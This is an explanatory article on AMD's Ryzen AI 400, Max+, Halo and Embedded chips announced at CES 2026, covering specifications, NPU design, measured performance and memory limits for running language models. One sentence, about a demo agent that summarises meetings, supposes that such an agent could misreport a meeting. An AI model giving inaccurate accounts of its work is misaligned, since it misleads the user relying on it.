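# AMD's AI PC and embedded chips from CES 2026: Ryzen AI 400, Ryzen AI Max+, Ryzen AI Halo and Ryzen AI Embedded

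## What AMD announced in January 2026

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chip designer, uses the brand name Ryzen AI for processors with built-in hardware for artificial intelligence. On 5 January 2026, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, AMD announced four groups of Ryzen AI products: the Ryzen AI 400 chips for laptops, two new Ryzen AI Max+ chips for more powerful laptops and small desktops, a small computer for AI developers called Ryzen AI Halo, and the Ryzen AI Embedded chips for cars, factories and robots. All of them run AI models on the device itself, whereas services such as ChatGPT run theirs in a data centre.

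Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, gave the show's opening keynote that evening. Its theme was "AI everywhere, for everyone", which *CES 2026*, in the trade magazine TWICE (2026), called the company's motto. Su said that more than a billion people now used AI and that AMD expected the number to pass five billion, according to the transcript in Rev's *AMD at CES 2026* (2026). She argued that this growth called for AI hardware in the cloud, in PCs and at the "edge", meaning computers inside cars, robots and machines. The PC products took up about fourteen minutes of the keynote.

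AMD also issued three press releases. In the one on the keynote, AMD (2026) also covered its data centre products: the Helios rack with its MI455X accelerators, the smaller MI440X and a preview of the MI500 series. In the release on PCs, AMD (2026) listed the models and dates for the laptop chips and the Halo, and included a desktop gaming chip, the Ryzen 7 9850X3D. In the third, AMD (2026) listed the models and dates for the embedded chips.

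### The chips and the four product groups

Each of these chips combines three kinds of processor in one package. The central processing unit (CPU) runs the operating system and ordinary programs. The graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers developed it to draw images, but neural networks use much the same arithmetic. The neural processing unit (NPU) runs only neural networks and uses little power, so it suits tasks that run for hours on a battery, such as translating speech during video calls. Large language models usually run on the GPU.

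Chip makers rate NPUs in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. The figure is a theoretical peak that depends on the number of arithmetic units, their clock speed and the precision of the numbers they process. Many chips can do twice as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so TOPS figures are comparable only at the same precision. AMD defines TOPS in a footnote as the maximum "in an optimal scenario" and warns that it "may not be typical".

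Microsoft gives the label "Copilot+ PC" only to Windows computers that meet its hardware requirements, which include an NPU of at least 40 TOPS. This threshold matters commercially regardless of how well TOPS predicts speed, and every Ryzen AI 400 chip meets it.

The more powerful machines rely on a different feature, unified memory. In a PC with a separate graphics card, the card has its own memory, and a model too large for it runs slowly or not at all. With unified memory, the CPU, GPU and NPU share one pool, so the GPU can run a model too large for most graphics cards, and programs do not have to keep two copies of the same data in sync. The drawback is speed. As the chip-industry newsletter More Than Moore (2026) pointed out in *AMD Client Updates at CES 2026*, unified memory is still ordinary computer memory. Sharing it does not increase its bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can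 read or write each second.

Model sizes come in parameters, the learned numbers that make up a neural network. With that, AMD's offer looked like this:

| Product | Intended buyer | Main specification | Promised date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 400 and PRO 400 | Consumers and companies buying laptops | Up to 12 CPU cores; NPU of 50 to 60 TOPS | First laptops in January 2026, more by the end of March; desktops in the second quarter |
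| Ryzen AI Max+ 392 and 388 | Buyers of premium thin laptops, workstations and mini-PCs | 12 or 8 CPU cores; large GPU; up to 128 GB of unified memory | From the first quarter |
| Ryzen AI Halo | AI developers | Up to 128 GB of unified memory; models of up to 200 billion parameters | Second quarter |
| Ryzen AI Embedded P100 and X100 | Makers of cars, industrial equipment and robots | P100 at launch: 4 or 6 CPU cores, NPU of 30 or 50 TOPS; X100: up to 16 cores | First P100 chips in production in the second quarter; X100 samples in the first half |

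### How a language model runs on such a chip

A language model processes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. It answers a request in two stages, and the hardware limits each differently.

In prompt processing, also known as prefill, the model works through the whole input. The chip can fetch a set of parameters from memory once and apply it to hundreds of tokens together, so most of the time goes on arithmetic, and a chip with more computing power finishes sooner. In token generation, or decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For every one of them the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again, only to do a little arithmetic with them. When the machine serves a single user, memory bandwidth is therefore what usually holds it back, and a simple division gives the ceiling:

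tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ amount of data read per token

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that size, a model with 80 billion parameters takes up 160 GB, more than any machine in the table can hold. Quantisation stores the same parameters in fewer bits but loses some accuracy. At 4 bits each, they take up 40 GB. This also lets the model run faster, because the computer has to read all the parameters to produce each token. A computer that reads 200 GB per second can produce at most five tokens per second with the 40 GB model.

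That example assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called "experts", and a small part of the network selects a few of them for each token. If the 80-billion-parameter model used only 4 billion parameters for each token, the chip would read about 2 GB per token, and the ceiling would rise from five tokens per second to a hundred. The model would still need 40 GB of memory, because the next token may use any of the experts. So computers with a lot of memory and moderate bandwidth, such as the Halo, can run mixture-of-experts models much faster than dense ones of the same size. Actual speeds are below these ceilings for both kinds of model, partly because the chip also has to read stored data about the conversation so far.

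Running an AI model on a GPU requires software that turns the model into instructions for that GPU. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has CUDA, and a great deal of AI software was written for it. AMD's open counterpart is ROCm. At CES, AMD announced ROCm support for the Ryzen AI 400 chips and said that the upcoming version 7.2 would extend compatibility on Windows and Linux. ROCm is for the GPU, so programs that use the NPU need a separate AMD package, Ryzen AI Software.

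### AMD's case for AI on the device

AMD (2026) used the slogan "AI Moves From the Cloud Into Your PC" on its page for the event. In *AI PCs* (2025), a November post for corporate buyers, AMD had already argued that local AI keeps data private by leaving it on the machine, responds faster because it doesn't wait for a distant server, lowers cloud computing bills, and works without an internet connection. On stage at CES, Ramin Hasani, chief executive of Liquid AI, which builds small models for devices, summarized the case as "privacy, speed, and continuity".

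In Hasani's demonstration, an AI agent on a laptop joined a sales meeting on the user's behalf, summarised it and drafted replies to emails. Su asked whether the agent could be trusted, and Hasani answered that everything ran locally and stayed under the user's control. Local processing settles who can see the data, but it doesn't prevent the agent from misreporting a meeting.

The case for running AI locally to avoid network delay is strongest for robots. Daniele Pucci, who heads the humanoid robot company Generative Bionics, said in the same keynote that a robot's touch, balance and safety loops "cannot wait for the cloud". A robot that is falling has no time to send data to a server and wait for a reply. The case is weaker for someone waiting for a page of text, because data centre hardware generates tokens much faster than a laptop does, and over a long answer that can easily outweigh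 the network delay.

AMD's *Agent Computers* (2026), a post from later that year, in May, gives the company's most detailed version of the cost argument. Cloud companies charge by the token, and agents use many tokens because they plan, call tools and revise for hours. The owner of a local machine pays for it once and then pays for electricity. AMD's product page for the Halo summarizes this as "No token tax". The post models a Halo that handles about 6 million tokens a day on $16.20 of electricity a month, and compares it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. On those assumptions, the owner avoids up to $750 a month in cloud charges and recovers the price of the machine in around six months.

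The result depends heavily on how busy the machine is. Six million tokens a day is about 70 per second, running continuously. AMD puts a single agent's use at upwards of one million a day. An owner running one agent at about that rate would save roughly a sixth as much, and the payback period would grow from six months to about three years. A small team that keeps several agents running all day would come much closer to the modelled saving. The calculation also holds only if a model small enough for the Halo can replace Sonnet 4.5, which may well be true for summarising documents or extracting data from them. AMD acknowledges that the outcome varies with utilisation and the choice of model.

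AMD's last argument concerns developers. The company sells chips for data centres, PCs and embedded devices, and promised "seamless cloud-to-client AI scaling" through ROCm in its keynote release. This means a developer could build a program on a laptop or a Halo and move it to AMD's data centre accelerators without rewriting it. For cars and factories, AMD offered a single software stack across CPU, GPU and NPU. This is the argument most specific to AMD, since rivals' laptops also keep data private and work offline.

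AMD's longer texts are more modest than the slogan. *Agent Computers* acknowledges that the hardest reasoning still requires the best cloud models and describes the future as hybrid. In a July 2026 update, AMD (2026) also presented local AI as a complement to the data centre, where the largest models would remain.

### The objection that the chips were not new

Several specialist publications saw the Ryzen AI 400 series, which AMD called "next-generation", as the previous year's chips under a new number. ServeTheHome's *AMD Reveals New Ryzen AI 400 Series* (2026) described it as "essentially the usual off-year hardware refresh". AMD brings out a new chip architecture roughly every two years, but PC makers want something new to sell every year, so in the years between, AMD raises the clock speeds a little and increases the model number. ServeTheHome reported that the series uses the same silicon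 as Strix Point and Krackan Point, AMD's code names for two designs that were on sale throughout 2025.

More Than Moore reached the same conclusion under the heading "A Mid-Cycle CPU Refresh" and attributed the gains to "better binning" of the same silicon. Binning means testing finished chips and selling the fastest ones as higher models. HotHardware's *AMD Goes All-In On AI At CES 2026* (2026) also found no apparent changes to the silicon. *AMD Launches the Ryzen AI 400 Series Processors* (2026), from the Microsoft and Windows news site Thurrott, calls the series "a relatively minor refresh" but considers that understandable, given how far AMD was already ahead of Intel.

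The objection also applies to chips outside the laptop line. The Max+ 392 and 388 use the same silicon, code-named Strix Halo, as the 2025 Max+ chips. More Than Moore described the embedded P100 as familiar computing blocks packaged for customers who care about long product lives and predictable timing. The claim that the Halo can run 200-billion-parameter models rested on a test AMD ran in November 2025 on an HP workstation with the existing Max+ 395.

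The critics were right about the hardware. AMD's specifications list the same generation of CPU, GPU and NPU designs as the year before. A laptop buyer choosing between a 300-series and a 400-series machine therefore has good reason to ask what the newer chip adds. The age of the designs matters less for the Halo. ServeTheHome considered the Max+ chips uniquely well suited to local language models among chips that run ordinary PC software, because they combine a large memory with high bandwidth and a strong GPU. More Than Moore also thought AMD's real progress was in software, where a year of work can change what the same chip can do.

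Because these products reuse old designs, many measurements of 2025 machines also apply to them.

### Kinds of evidence

Specifications show the largest model that fits in memory and, by the division above, the highest speed at which it could generate text, but not how close a real program comes to those limits. AMD's tests measure real programs, but AMD chose the programs, settings and competitors, so the results are best read as what the chips do under favourable conditions. Independent reviewers make those choices themselves and often run the same task on rival machines, though a review usually covers only one or two computers and a software version that may be out of date within months. Users' reports are useful for finding crashes, missing features and installations that take hours, but they are a poor guide to how common these problems are. Prices, delivery dates and sales figures show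 whether people could get the machines and wanted them, but not whether anyone bought a laptop for its NPU.

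## The Ryzen AI 400 chips and how they differ from the 300 series

AMD announced seven Ryzen AI 400 chips for consumer laptops and six PRO versions for company laptops. They all have a base clock of 2.0 GHz, two threads per core (each core can work on two streams of instructions at once) and a power range of 15 to 54 watts. The laptop maker chooses a setting within that range to suit the machine's cooling and battery, so two laptops with the same chip can run at quite different speeds. The other specifications vary by model:

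| Model | CPU cores | Top clock | Total cache | Graphics units | NPU TOPS | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 475 | 12 | 5.2 GHz | 36 MB | 16 | 60 | Consumer, PRO |
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 | 12 | 5.2 GHz | 36 MB | 16 | 55 | Consumer, PRO |
| Ryzen AI 9 465 | 10 | 5.0 GHz | 34 MB | 12 | 50 | Consumer, PRO |
| Ryzen AI 7 450 | 8 | 5.1 GHz | 24 MB | 8 | 50 | Consumer, PRO |
| Ryzen AI 7 445 | 6 | 4.6 GHz | 14 MB | 4 | 50 | Consumer |
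| Ryzen AI 5 440 | 6 | 4.8 GHz | 22 MB | 4 | 50 | PRO |
| Ryzen AI 5 435 | 6 | 4.5 GHz | 14 MB | 4 | 50 | Consumer, PRO |
| Ryzen AI 5 430 | 4 | 4.5 GHz | 12 MB | 4 | 50 | Consumer |

Cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that reduces how often the processor has to access main memory. Graphics units, which AMD calls compute units, are the identical blocks that make up the GPU.

The product names don't reliably indicate the specifications in this table. AMD advertises the series with "up to 60 TOPS", but only the HX 475 has that rating. The HX 470 is rated at 55 TOPS and matches the HX 475 in every other column, and the remaining models are all rated at 50. The name "Ryzen AI 7" covers both the 8-core 450 and the 6-core 445, which has half the graphics units and little more than half the cache. In AMD's table, the 445 differs from the Ryzen AI 5 435 only by 100 MHz of clock speed. The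 Ryzen AI 5 PRO 440 has a higher clock speed than the Ryzen AI 7 445 and 8 MB more cache.

Core counts alone can mislead because, as More Than Moore explains, AMD mixes full-size cores (Zen 5) with compact ones (Zen 5c). Both run the same programs, but the compact cores have half as much of the largest cache and a lower maximum clock. The 12-core chips have four full-size cores and eight compact ones. The 450 has four of each, so it has as many full-size cores as the HX 475. The 430 has only one full-size core.

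### What changed from the 300 series

Most models have a direct predecessor. The table compares one chip each from the top, middle and bottom of the range:

| | HX 375 → HX 475 | Ryzen AI 7 350 → 450 | Earlier four-core chip → 430 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 12, unchanged | 8, unchanged | 4, unchanged |
| Top CPU clock | 5.1 → 5.2 GHz | 5.0 → 5.1 GHz | 4.5 GHz, unchanged |
| Memory speed (million transfers per second) | 8,000 → 8,533 | 8,000 → 8,533 | 8,000, unchanged |
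| Graphics units | 16, unchanged | 8, unchanged | 2 → 4 |
| NPU rating | 55 → 60 TOPS | 50 TOPS, unchanged | 50 TOPS, unchanged |

The HX 475 also has a 7% higher graphics clock, up from 2.9 to 3.1 GHz. Its memory speed rises by 7%, its CPU clock by 2%, and its NPU rating by 9%. HotHardware noted that the HX 470's 55 TOPS only matches the older HX 375's rating.

For language models, the faster memory is the more useful change. These chips move 16 bytes per transfer, so their theoretical bandwidth rises from 128 to about 137 GB per second. A dense model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 GB, and its theoretical maximum speed rises from 32 to 34 tokens per second. HotHardware doubted that the higher clocks would make any real difference, because power or memory bandwidth already limits these chips in most work. That doubt is reasonable, since the power range didn't change.

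The 430, the cheapest chip in the series, changed the most. ServeTheHome pointed out that AMD doubled its graphics units from two to four, which should nearly double its graphics performance. Every chip in the new series now has at least four. More Than Moore called the 430 effectively unchanged, which is true of its CPU.

AMD's code name for the 400 series, "Gorgon Point", covers both reused chip designs, Strix Point and Krackan Point. Strix Point is a single piece of silicon of about 232 square millimetres, according to TechPowerUp, and Krackan Point is a smaller one with the same technologies. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware described Gorgon Point as a drop-in replacement for Strix Point in the same package, so manufacturers could reuse their existing laptop designs.

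ServeTheHome inferred from the published specifications that the HX 475, HX 470 and 465 use Strix Point and the 445, 435 and 430 use Krackan Point, though it allowed that the chips could be a newer revision of the same silicon. The 450 is uncertain. Its core count fits Krackan Point, and HotHardware's pre-launch report *AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 Spotted With 12 Cores At 5.25GHz* also put it there, but it is the only chip of that size with the faster memory. ServeTheHome suspected that AMD might be using partly defective Strix Point chips for it. The evidence on the NPU is firmer, because *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by AMD engineers, treats the 300 and 400 series as having the same NPU architecture, XDNA 2.

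### How the NPU works

The XDNA 2 NPU is a grid of 32 small processors, called compute tiles, in four rows and eight columns. Each compute tile has 64 KB of its own memory. Each column also has a 512 KB memory tile and an interface tile that connects it to the computer's main memory. The whole NPU has about 6 MB of memory, a tiny fraction of the size of a language model, so data has to stream through the grid constantly.

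A program on a CPU asks for data when it needs it, and the core waits if the data is not in its cache. The NPU works the other way round. The program fixes in advance which tile does what, and circuits called DMA engines (for "direct memory access") push the data to the tiles along planned routes. Taka, Roesti and colleagues (2025), in *Striking the Balance*, describe how this works for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network:

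1. The interface tiles read strips of the two input matrices from main memory, and the memory tiles pass them on in smaller blocks.
2. Each block of the first matrix goes to all the tiles in a row, and each block of the second to all the tiles in a column. One read from main memory therefore serves several tiles.
3. Each tile multiplies its two blocks and adds the product to a running total. Meanwhile the DMA engines load the next two blocks into a second buffer, so that the tile doesn't have to wait.
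4. When a tile has finished its part of the result, the DMA engines carry it back through the memory tile to main memory.

The NPU has no caches, so cache misses can't occur and its timing is predictable. AnandTech's *AMD Ryzen AI 300* lists live video and audio processing among the uses that benefit. The NPU can run up to eight models at once and cut power to idle columns, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD deep-dives Zen 5 architecture*.

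The disadvantage is that somebody has to work out the plan. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a compiler produces two files for each program. One sets the routes and loads the tiles' instructions, and the other runs on a microcontroller that directs the work. Switching plans is slow. Taka and colleagues needed 4.9 milliseconds to reconfigure the whole grid and 5.2 milliseconds to multiply two matrices of about 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, so a program that loaded a new plan for each such multiplication would spend almost half its time loading. The researchers avoided this by keeping one plan for matrices of all sizes and changing only two settings.

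The NPU handles 8-bit and 16-bit integers, a 16-bit floating-point format called bfloat16, and block floating point, which the first XDNA generation lacked. TOPS ratings usually refer to 8-bit integers, and developers have to quantise a model to use that format. Block floating point lets them skip that step. An ordinary floating-point number has its own exponent, which sets its scale. In the block format, eight numbers share one 8-bit exponent and each keeps 8 bits for its digits, which averages nine bits per number. The hardware can multiply these digits as fast as 8-bit integers. Accuracy is close to that of 16-bit numbers, but when one number in a block is much larger than the rest, the small ones lose digits.

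### Where the 60 TOPS comes from

In one clock cycle, a tile can multiply two blocks of 8 by 8 numbers. That takes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 multiplications, each with an addition, and chip makers count these as 1,024 operations. The rest is simple:

1,024 operations × 32 tiles × 1.8 billion cycles per second ≈ 59 trillion operations per second

AMD's Linux driver uses the same formula. In *accel/amdxdna*, which Limonciello (2026) reviewed for AMD, the driver multiplies 4,096 by the number of columns and the clock speed. The 4,096 is the number of operations one column performs per clock cycle, with 1,024 from each of its four tiles.

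The design fixes everything in this formula except the clock speed. A rating of 50 TOPS corresponds to 1.53 GHz, 55 to 1.68 GHz and 60 to 1.83 GHz, so a 20% higher clock accounts for the whole increase from 50 to 60. AMD had earlier taken the first XDNA generation from 10 to 16 TOPS through clock speed alone, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 5 Technical Deep Dive*.

The higher clock wasn't new in 2026 either. A driver update by Hou (2024), in *accel/amdxdna*, lists NPU speeds of up to 1.8 GHz, more than a year before the 400 series. At least one older chip ran at about that speed. Taka and colleagues tested a mini-PC with a Ryzen AI 7 350, which is rated at 50 TOPS, in the NPU's "turbo" mode. In one test, each tile averaged 343 multiply-and-add steps per cycle and the whole grid reached 37.35 trillion operations per second. That requires a clock of at least 1.70 GHz, above the 1.53 GHz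 that 50 TOPS implies. The rating is probably the speed AMD promises for a model, and some chips can exceed it.

### How much of the peak programs reach

Several groups have measured how fast the NPU runs real calculations. The University of Jena's *hello xdna* (2026) documents a program hand-written for a single tile. Taka and colleagues, from the University of Texas at Austin and AMD, used all 32 tiles for matrix multiplication. Wang and colleagues ran attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, on a Ryzen AI 9 HX 370. *TileFuse* (2026) presents a software library for quantised language models and cites an earlier record for block floating point. The thesis *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (2026) gives that library's best speed.

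| Calculation | Trillion operations per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication on one tile, block floating point | 1.76 | 95% |
| Matrix multiplication, 8-bit integers | 38.05 | 65% |
| The same, with results kept at 32 bits | 25.31 | 43% |
| Matrix multiplication, block floating point | 28.5 | 48% |
| Matrix multiplication, bfloat16 | 14.71 | 25% |
| Matrix multiplication with 4-bit parameters (TileFuse) | 12 | 20% |
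| Attention, bfloat16 | 3.62 | 8% |

The shares for matrix multiplication on the whole grid are relative to a peak of 59 TOPS. For attention, the peak is 43 TOPS because Wang and colleagues fixed the clock at 1.3 GHz.

A single tile runs very close to its peak speed, so the arithmetic hardware can deliver the performance AMD claims, but it is difficult to supply all 32 tiles with data at once. Taka and colleagues found that the NPU in their mini-PC could exchange only about 50 GB per second with main memory. When they used the block sizes that were fastest on a single tile, the whole grid reached only 17.86 trillion operations per second in a test with 8-bit inputs and 16-bit results. Those blocks were so small that the NPU had to read the same data repeatedly. By the paper's formulas, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices moved about 440 MB with these blocks and about 245 MB with larger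 ones. The larger blocks made each tile less efficient but raised the grid's speed to 30.77 trillion operations per second.

Attention has a different problem. Softmax, the step between its two matrix multiplications that turns scores into proportions, takes up more than half of the instructions but adds little to the operation count. Throughput also depends heavily on how the program uses the grid. When Wang and colleagues ran each step separately and sent the intermediate results through main memory, they got about 0.46 trillion operations per second on long inputs. Keeping those results inside the tiles raised this to the 3.62 trillion in the table, an eightfold gain on the same chip and far more than the 20% from a higher clock.

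Specialists, many of them AMD employees with detailed knowledge of the hardware, got these results by tuning one calculation at a time. Ordinary applications will probably use less of the peak. The TOPS rating hardly matters for a language model's token generation, which depends on memory bandwidth. At 50 GB per second, a 4 GB model could produce at most about 12 tokens per second, whether the chip is rated at 50 or 60 TOPS. A laptop with faster memory may do better than that mini-PC, but memory bandwidth would still limit its speed.

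Energy efficiency is the stronger argument for the NPU. On inputs of about 32,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues got 6.5 times as much attention work per joule from the NPU as from the GPU on the same chip, and 31.5 times as much as from the CPU, even though the NPU ran at only 8% of its peak. The GPU also ran an optimised program, so the comparison looks fair, although it covers only one part of a language model.

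### The PRO and desktop versions

The PRO chips have the same cores, clocks and AI performance as the consumer chips with the same numbers. ServeTheHome describes them as the same silicon with AMD's business features enabled. These include Memory Guard, which encrypts the computer's memory, and remote management, which lets administrators diagnose and restore a machine without going to the employee's desk. AMD also promises long-term platform stability. More Than Moore cautions that many of the business features, including Microsoft's Pluton security processor, work only if the laptop maker supports them.

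On 2 March 2026, at the Mobile World Congress trade show in Barcelona, AMD announced the desktop versions. There are three basic models, and their main specifications match those of the laptop chips with the same numbers:

| Model | CPU cores | Top clock | Total cache | Graphics units | NPU TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 7 450G | 8 | 5.1 GHz | 24 MB | 8 | Up to 50 |
| Ryzen AI 5 440G | 6 | 4.8 GHz | 22 MB | 4 | Up to 50 |
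| Ryzen AI 5 435G | 6 | 4.5 GHz | 14 MB | 4 | Up to 50 |

These chips run at 65 watts. Each also comes in a 35-watt version whose name ends in "GE", and all six have PRO counterparts, which makes twelve chips. AMD called them the first desktop processors to support Copilot+ features.

The desktop range stops at the middle of the laptop range, with no 12-core chip, none with 16 graphics units and none above 50 TOPS. The chips fit AM5, AMD's standard desktop socket, but 3DTested reported that AMD would supply them only inside finished PCs, not as boxed processors for people who build their own computers. AMD expected the first of those PCs, from makers including HP and Lenovo, in the second quarter of 2026.

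## The Ryzen AI Max+ chips and the Halo: what their memory lets them run

The Ryzen AI Max+ chips use the same CPU, GPU and NPU designs as the Ryzen AI 400 laptop chips, but they have 40 graphics units, compared with 16 in the best laptop chip, and their connection to memory is twice as wide. The memory size, memory bandwidth and GPU speed of a machine with one of these chips are enough to work out which language models it can hold and the highest speed at which it could run them.

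### The Max+ 392 and 388

Before January 2026, only the 16-core Max+ 395 had all 40 graphics units. The 12-core Max 390 and the 8-core Max 385 had 32. The new 392 and 388 have the same CPU and NPU specifications as the 390 and 385 (Thacker, 2026), so the larger GPU is essentially the only difference. According to Tom's Guide's *Two new AMD Ryzen AI Max+ chips just dropped*, the larger GPU raises peak graphics performance from 48 to 60 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second), the same as the 395's.

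The 392 has a base clock of 3.2 GHz and 76 MB of cache, and the 388 has 3.6 GHz and 40 MB. Both have a top clock of 5.0 GHz, 100 MHz below the 395, along with a 50 TOPS NPU and a power range of 45 to 120 watts. According to PC Gamer's *The AMD Ryzen AI Max range gets two more entries*, each chip in the family has one large piece of silicon that contains the GPU, plus one or two smaller pieces, called chiplets, with the CPU cores. The 388 has less cache because it has only one CPU chiplet, so it lacks the cache and cores that a second one would add.

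Games are the clearest reason for a laptop maker to want fewer cores with the same graphics. PC Gamer reported that some games run badly across two CPU chiplets unless the player uses a program to confine them to one. The 388 avoids this problem. HotHardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 388 Breaks Cover* added that most games don't benefit from the 395's extra cores but could well use its extra graphics power. Rahul Tikoo, a senior vice president at AMD, told Gizmodo that the 388 is "really targeted for gamers".

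Cost is another reason. AMD said the two chips let manufacturers aim at "both premium and upper mid-range systems", and a chip with one CPU chiplet needs less silicon than a chip with two. In a thin machine, having one chiplet may also leave more power for the GPU, because the CPU and GPU share a power budget.

Judging by its specifications, the 388 looks like a bargain for running language models, because the GPU does nearly all the work and the 388 has the same GPU and memory connection as the 395. The 395's 16 CPU cores are more useful when the model works as an agent. An agent that writes software, for example, also has to compile and test it, which is CPU work. *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495* (Lilly, 2026) quotes AMD's October statement on the second Halo, in which the company said such workflows "need CPU performance for orchestration".

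### The first Halo

The Ryzen AI Halo is AMD's own mini-PC around the Max+ 395. It is 15 cm square and 4.5 cm high, about a litre in volume, and weighs less than 1.2 kg. AMD lists this hardware:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| CPU | 16 cores, 32 threads |
| GPU | 40 graphics units |
| Memory | 128 GB at 8,000 million transfers per second |
| Memory bandwidth | 256 GB per second |
| Storage | 2 TB solid-state drive |
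| Network | 10-gigabit Ethernet, Wi-Fi 7, Bluetooth 5.4 |
| Connectors | Three USB-C ports and a fourth for power, one HDMI |
| Power rating | 120 watts |
| Operating system | Linux or Windows 11 |

The drive and the network port matter more here than in an ordinary PC because model files are large. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that OpenAI released in August 2025, takes up about 61 GB. The drive has room for about thirty models of that size. Copying one from another computer takes at least 49 seconds over the Ethernet port, compared with more than eight minutes over a common 1-gigabit connection.

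Everything in the table is also available outside AMD's box. HP, Asus and the Chinese mini-PC maker GMKtec had already built computers with the Max+ 395 and 128 GB of memory. The calculations below apply to those machines too, provided their memory runs at the same speed. The Halo mainly adds software that AMD has installed and checked in advance.

### The 192 GB version and the Max PRO 400 chips

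In May 2026 AMD (2026) announced three successors to the Max 300 chips, the Max PRO 400 series, with the code name Gorgon Halo. In October it put the fastest of them, the Max+ PRO 495, into a second version of the Halo with 192 GB of memory. The table sets the three chips beside the ones they follow:

| Chip | CPU cores | Top clock | Total cache | Graphics units | NPU TOPS | Maximum memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
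| Max+ 388 | 8 | 5.0 GHz | 40 MB | 40 | 50 | 128 GB |
| Max+ 392 | 12 | 5.0 GHz | 76 MB | 40 | 50 | 128 GB |
| Max+ 395 | 16 | 5.1 GHz | 80 MB | 40 | 50 | 128 GB |
| Max PRO 485 | 8 | 5.0 GHz | 40 MB | 32 | 50 | 192 GB |
| Max PRO 490 | 12 | 5.0 GHz | 76 MB | 32 | 50 | 192 GB |
| Max+ PRO 495 | 16 | 5.2 GHz | 80 MB | 40 | 55 | 192 GB |

Very little changed apart from the last column. HotHardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Max 400* lists a 100 MHz increase for both the CPU and GPU of the top model. The two smaller chips have 32 graphics units, Tom's Hardware notes, fewer than the full 40 that AMD gave the 392 and 388 only months earlier.

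The 495's memory is also slightly faster, at 8,533 million transfers per second, compared with AMD's official 8,000 for the older chips. According to HotHardware's *AMD Ryzen AI MAX+ 495 Leaks*, several manufacturers had already run the older chips' memory at the higher speed. Krause's *Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495* reports an early comparison of two GMKtec machines in which the 495 was 3 to 11% ahead of the 395 in graphics benchmarks, though the machines had different coolers.

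Ryan Shrout, an analyst at Shrout Research, told GamesBeat that the new chips' CPU and GPU are a small step, "but memory is the real one". He considers capacity the most important specification because it determines which models fit. He is right about fit, but a model's speed also depends on bandwidth, which AMD raised much less than capacity.

### Bandwidth

The Max+ chips have a 256-bit memory connection, so each transfer moves 256 bits. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes:

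256 bits × 8,000 million transfers per second ÷ 8 = 256 GB per second

By the same calculation, the 495's faster memory has a bandwidth of 273 GB per second, about twice that of the fastest Ryzen AI 400 laptop chips.

The cheaper chips in the family keep the full memory bandwidth. AMD lists the same 256-bit connection and memory speed for a Max 300 chip with only 32 graphics units, and does the same for a 32-unit chip in the 400 series. The extra graphics units of a 395 or 495 should therefore make little difference to generating text, which is limited by bandwidth, but they should help with reading long inputs.

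The second Halo has 50% more memory than the first but only 7% more bandwidth, so reading its entire memory once takes 0.7 seconds instead of half a second. It can hold larger models, but a dense model that fills its memory will run more slowly than one that fills the first Halo's.

### Capacity

The memory a model needs for its parameters is easy to calculate:

number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 = bytes of memory

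At 4 bits each, 200 billion parameters take up 100 GB and 300 billion take up 150 GB. AMD's claims of 200 billion parameters for the first Halo and 300 billion for the second are based on these sizes. *Meet the Next AMD Ryzen™ AI Halo* (Eng, 2026) repeated both claims at the October launch.

Both sums leave out the memory used by the operating system and other programs, and the data the model stores about every token in the conversation so far. That data grows with the length of the text, so a model that just fits in memory with a short question may run out with a long document.

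They also assume exactly 4 bits per parameter, and most "4-bit" files use more. Quantisation software usually stores a scale factor for each small group of parameters, and it often leaves the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. File sizes show how much this adds. GPT-OSS 120B has 116.8 billion parameters in about 61 GB, which is 4.2 bits each. Can I Run's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B on AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 (128GB)*, a page from a web calculator, gives 74.9 GB for a popular 4-bit version of that model, from the French company Mistral. That is 4.7 bits per parameter. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B, Can I Run's *Qwen 3.5 122B A10B on AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 (128GB)* lists 74 GB in the same format, or 4.9 bits. (The calculator's file sizes look sound, but its estimates of the memory required are rough. For one heavily compressed version of the Mistral model, the estimate is smaller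 than the file.)

The difference affects AMD's claims. At 4.7 to 4.9 bits per parameter, a 200-billion-parameter model takes up about 120 GB, and a 300-billion-parameter model about 180 GB. The GPU on the second Halo can use at most 160 GB, so a 300-billion-parameter model fits only at 4.27 bits or less. A format as compact as that of GPT-OSS would just fit, leaving about 3 GB for the conversation.

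### Why AMD gave two figures on the same day

On 5 January AMD published two different limits on model size for the same 128 GB of memory. The limit was 128 billion parameters for the Max+ 392 and 388 in the keynote release, and 200 billion for the Halo in the PC release. The difference can't be due to the number of CPU cores, and AMD didn't explain it in either release.

The operating system probably does. On Windows, the user reserves part of the memory for the GPU through a setting AMD calls Variable Graphics Memory. A 128 GB machine can reserve 96 GB. AMD's *How To Run OpenAI’s GPT-OSS 20B and 120B Models* (2025) mentions that AMD had just upgraded the Max+ 395 "to run up to 128 Billion parameters in Windows". The keynote release gives the same figure, which most likely comes from that upgrade.

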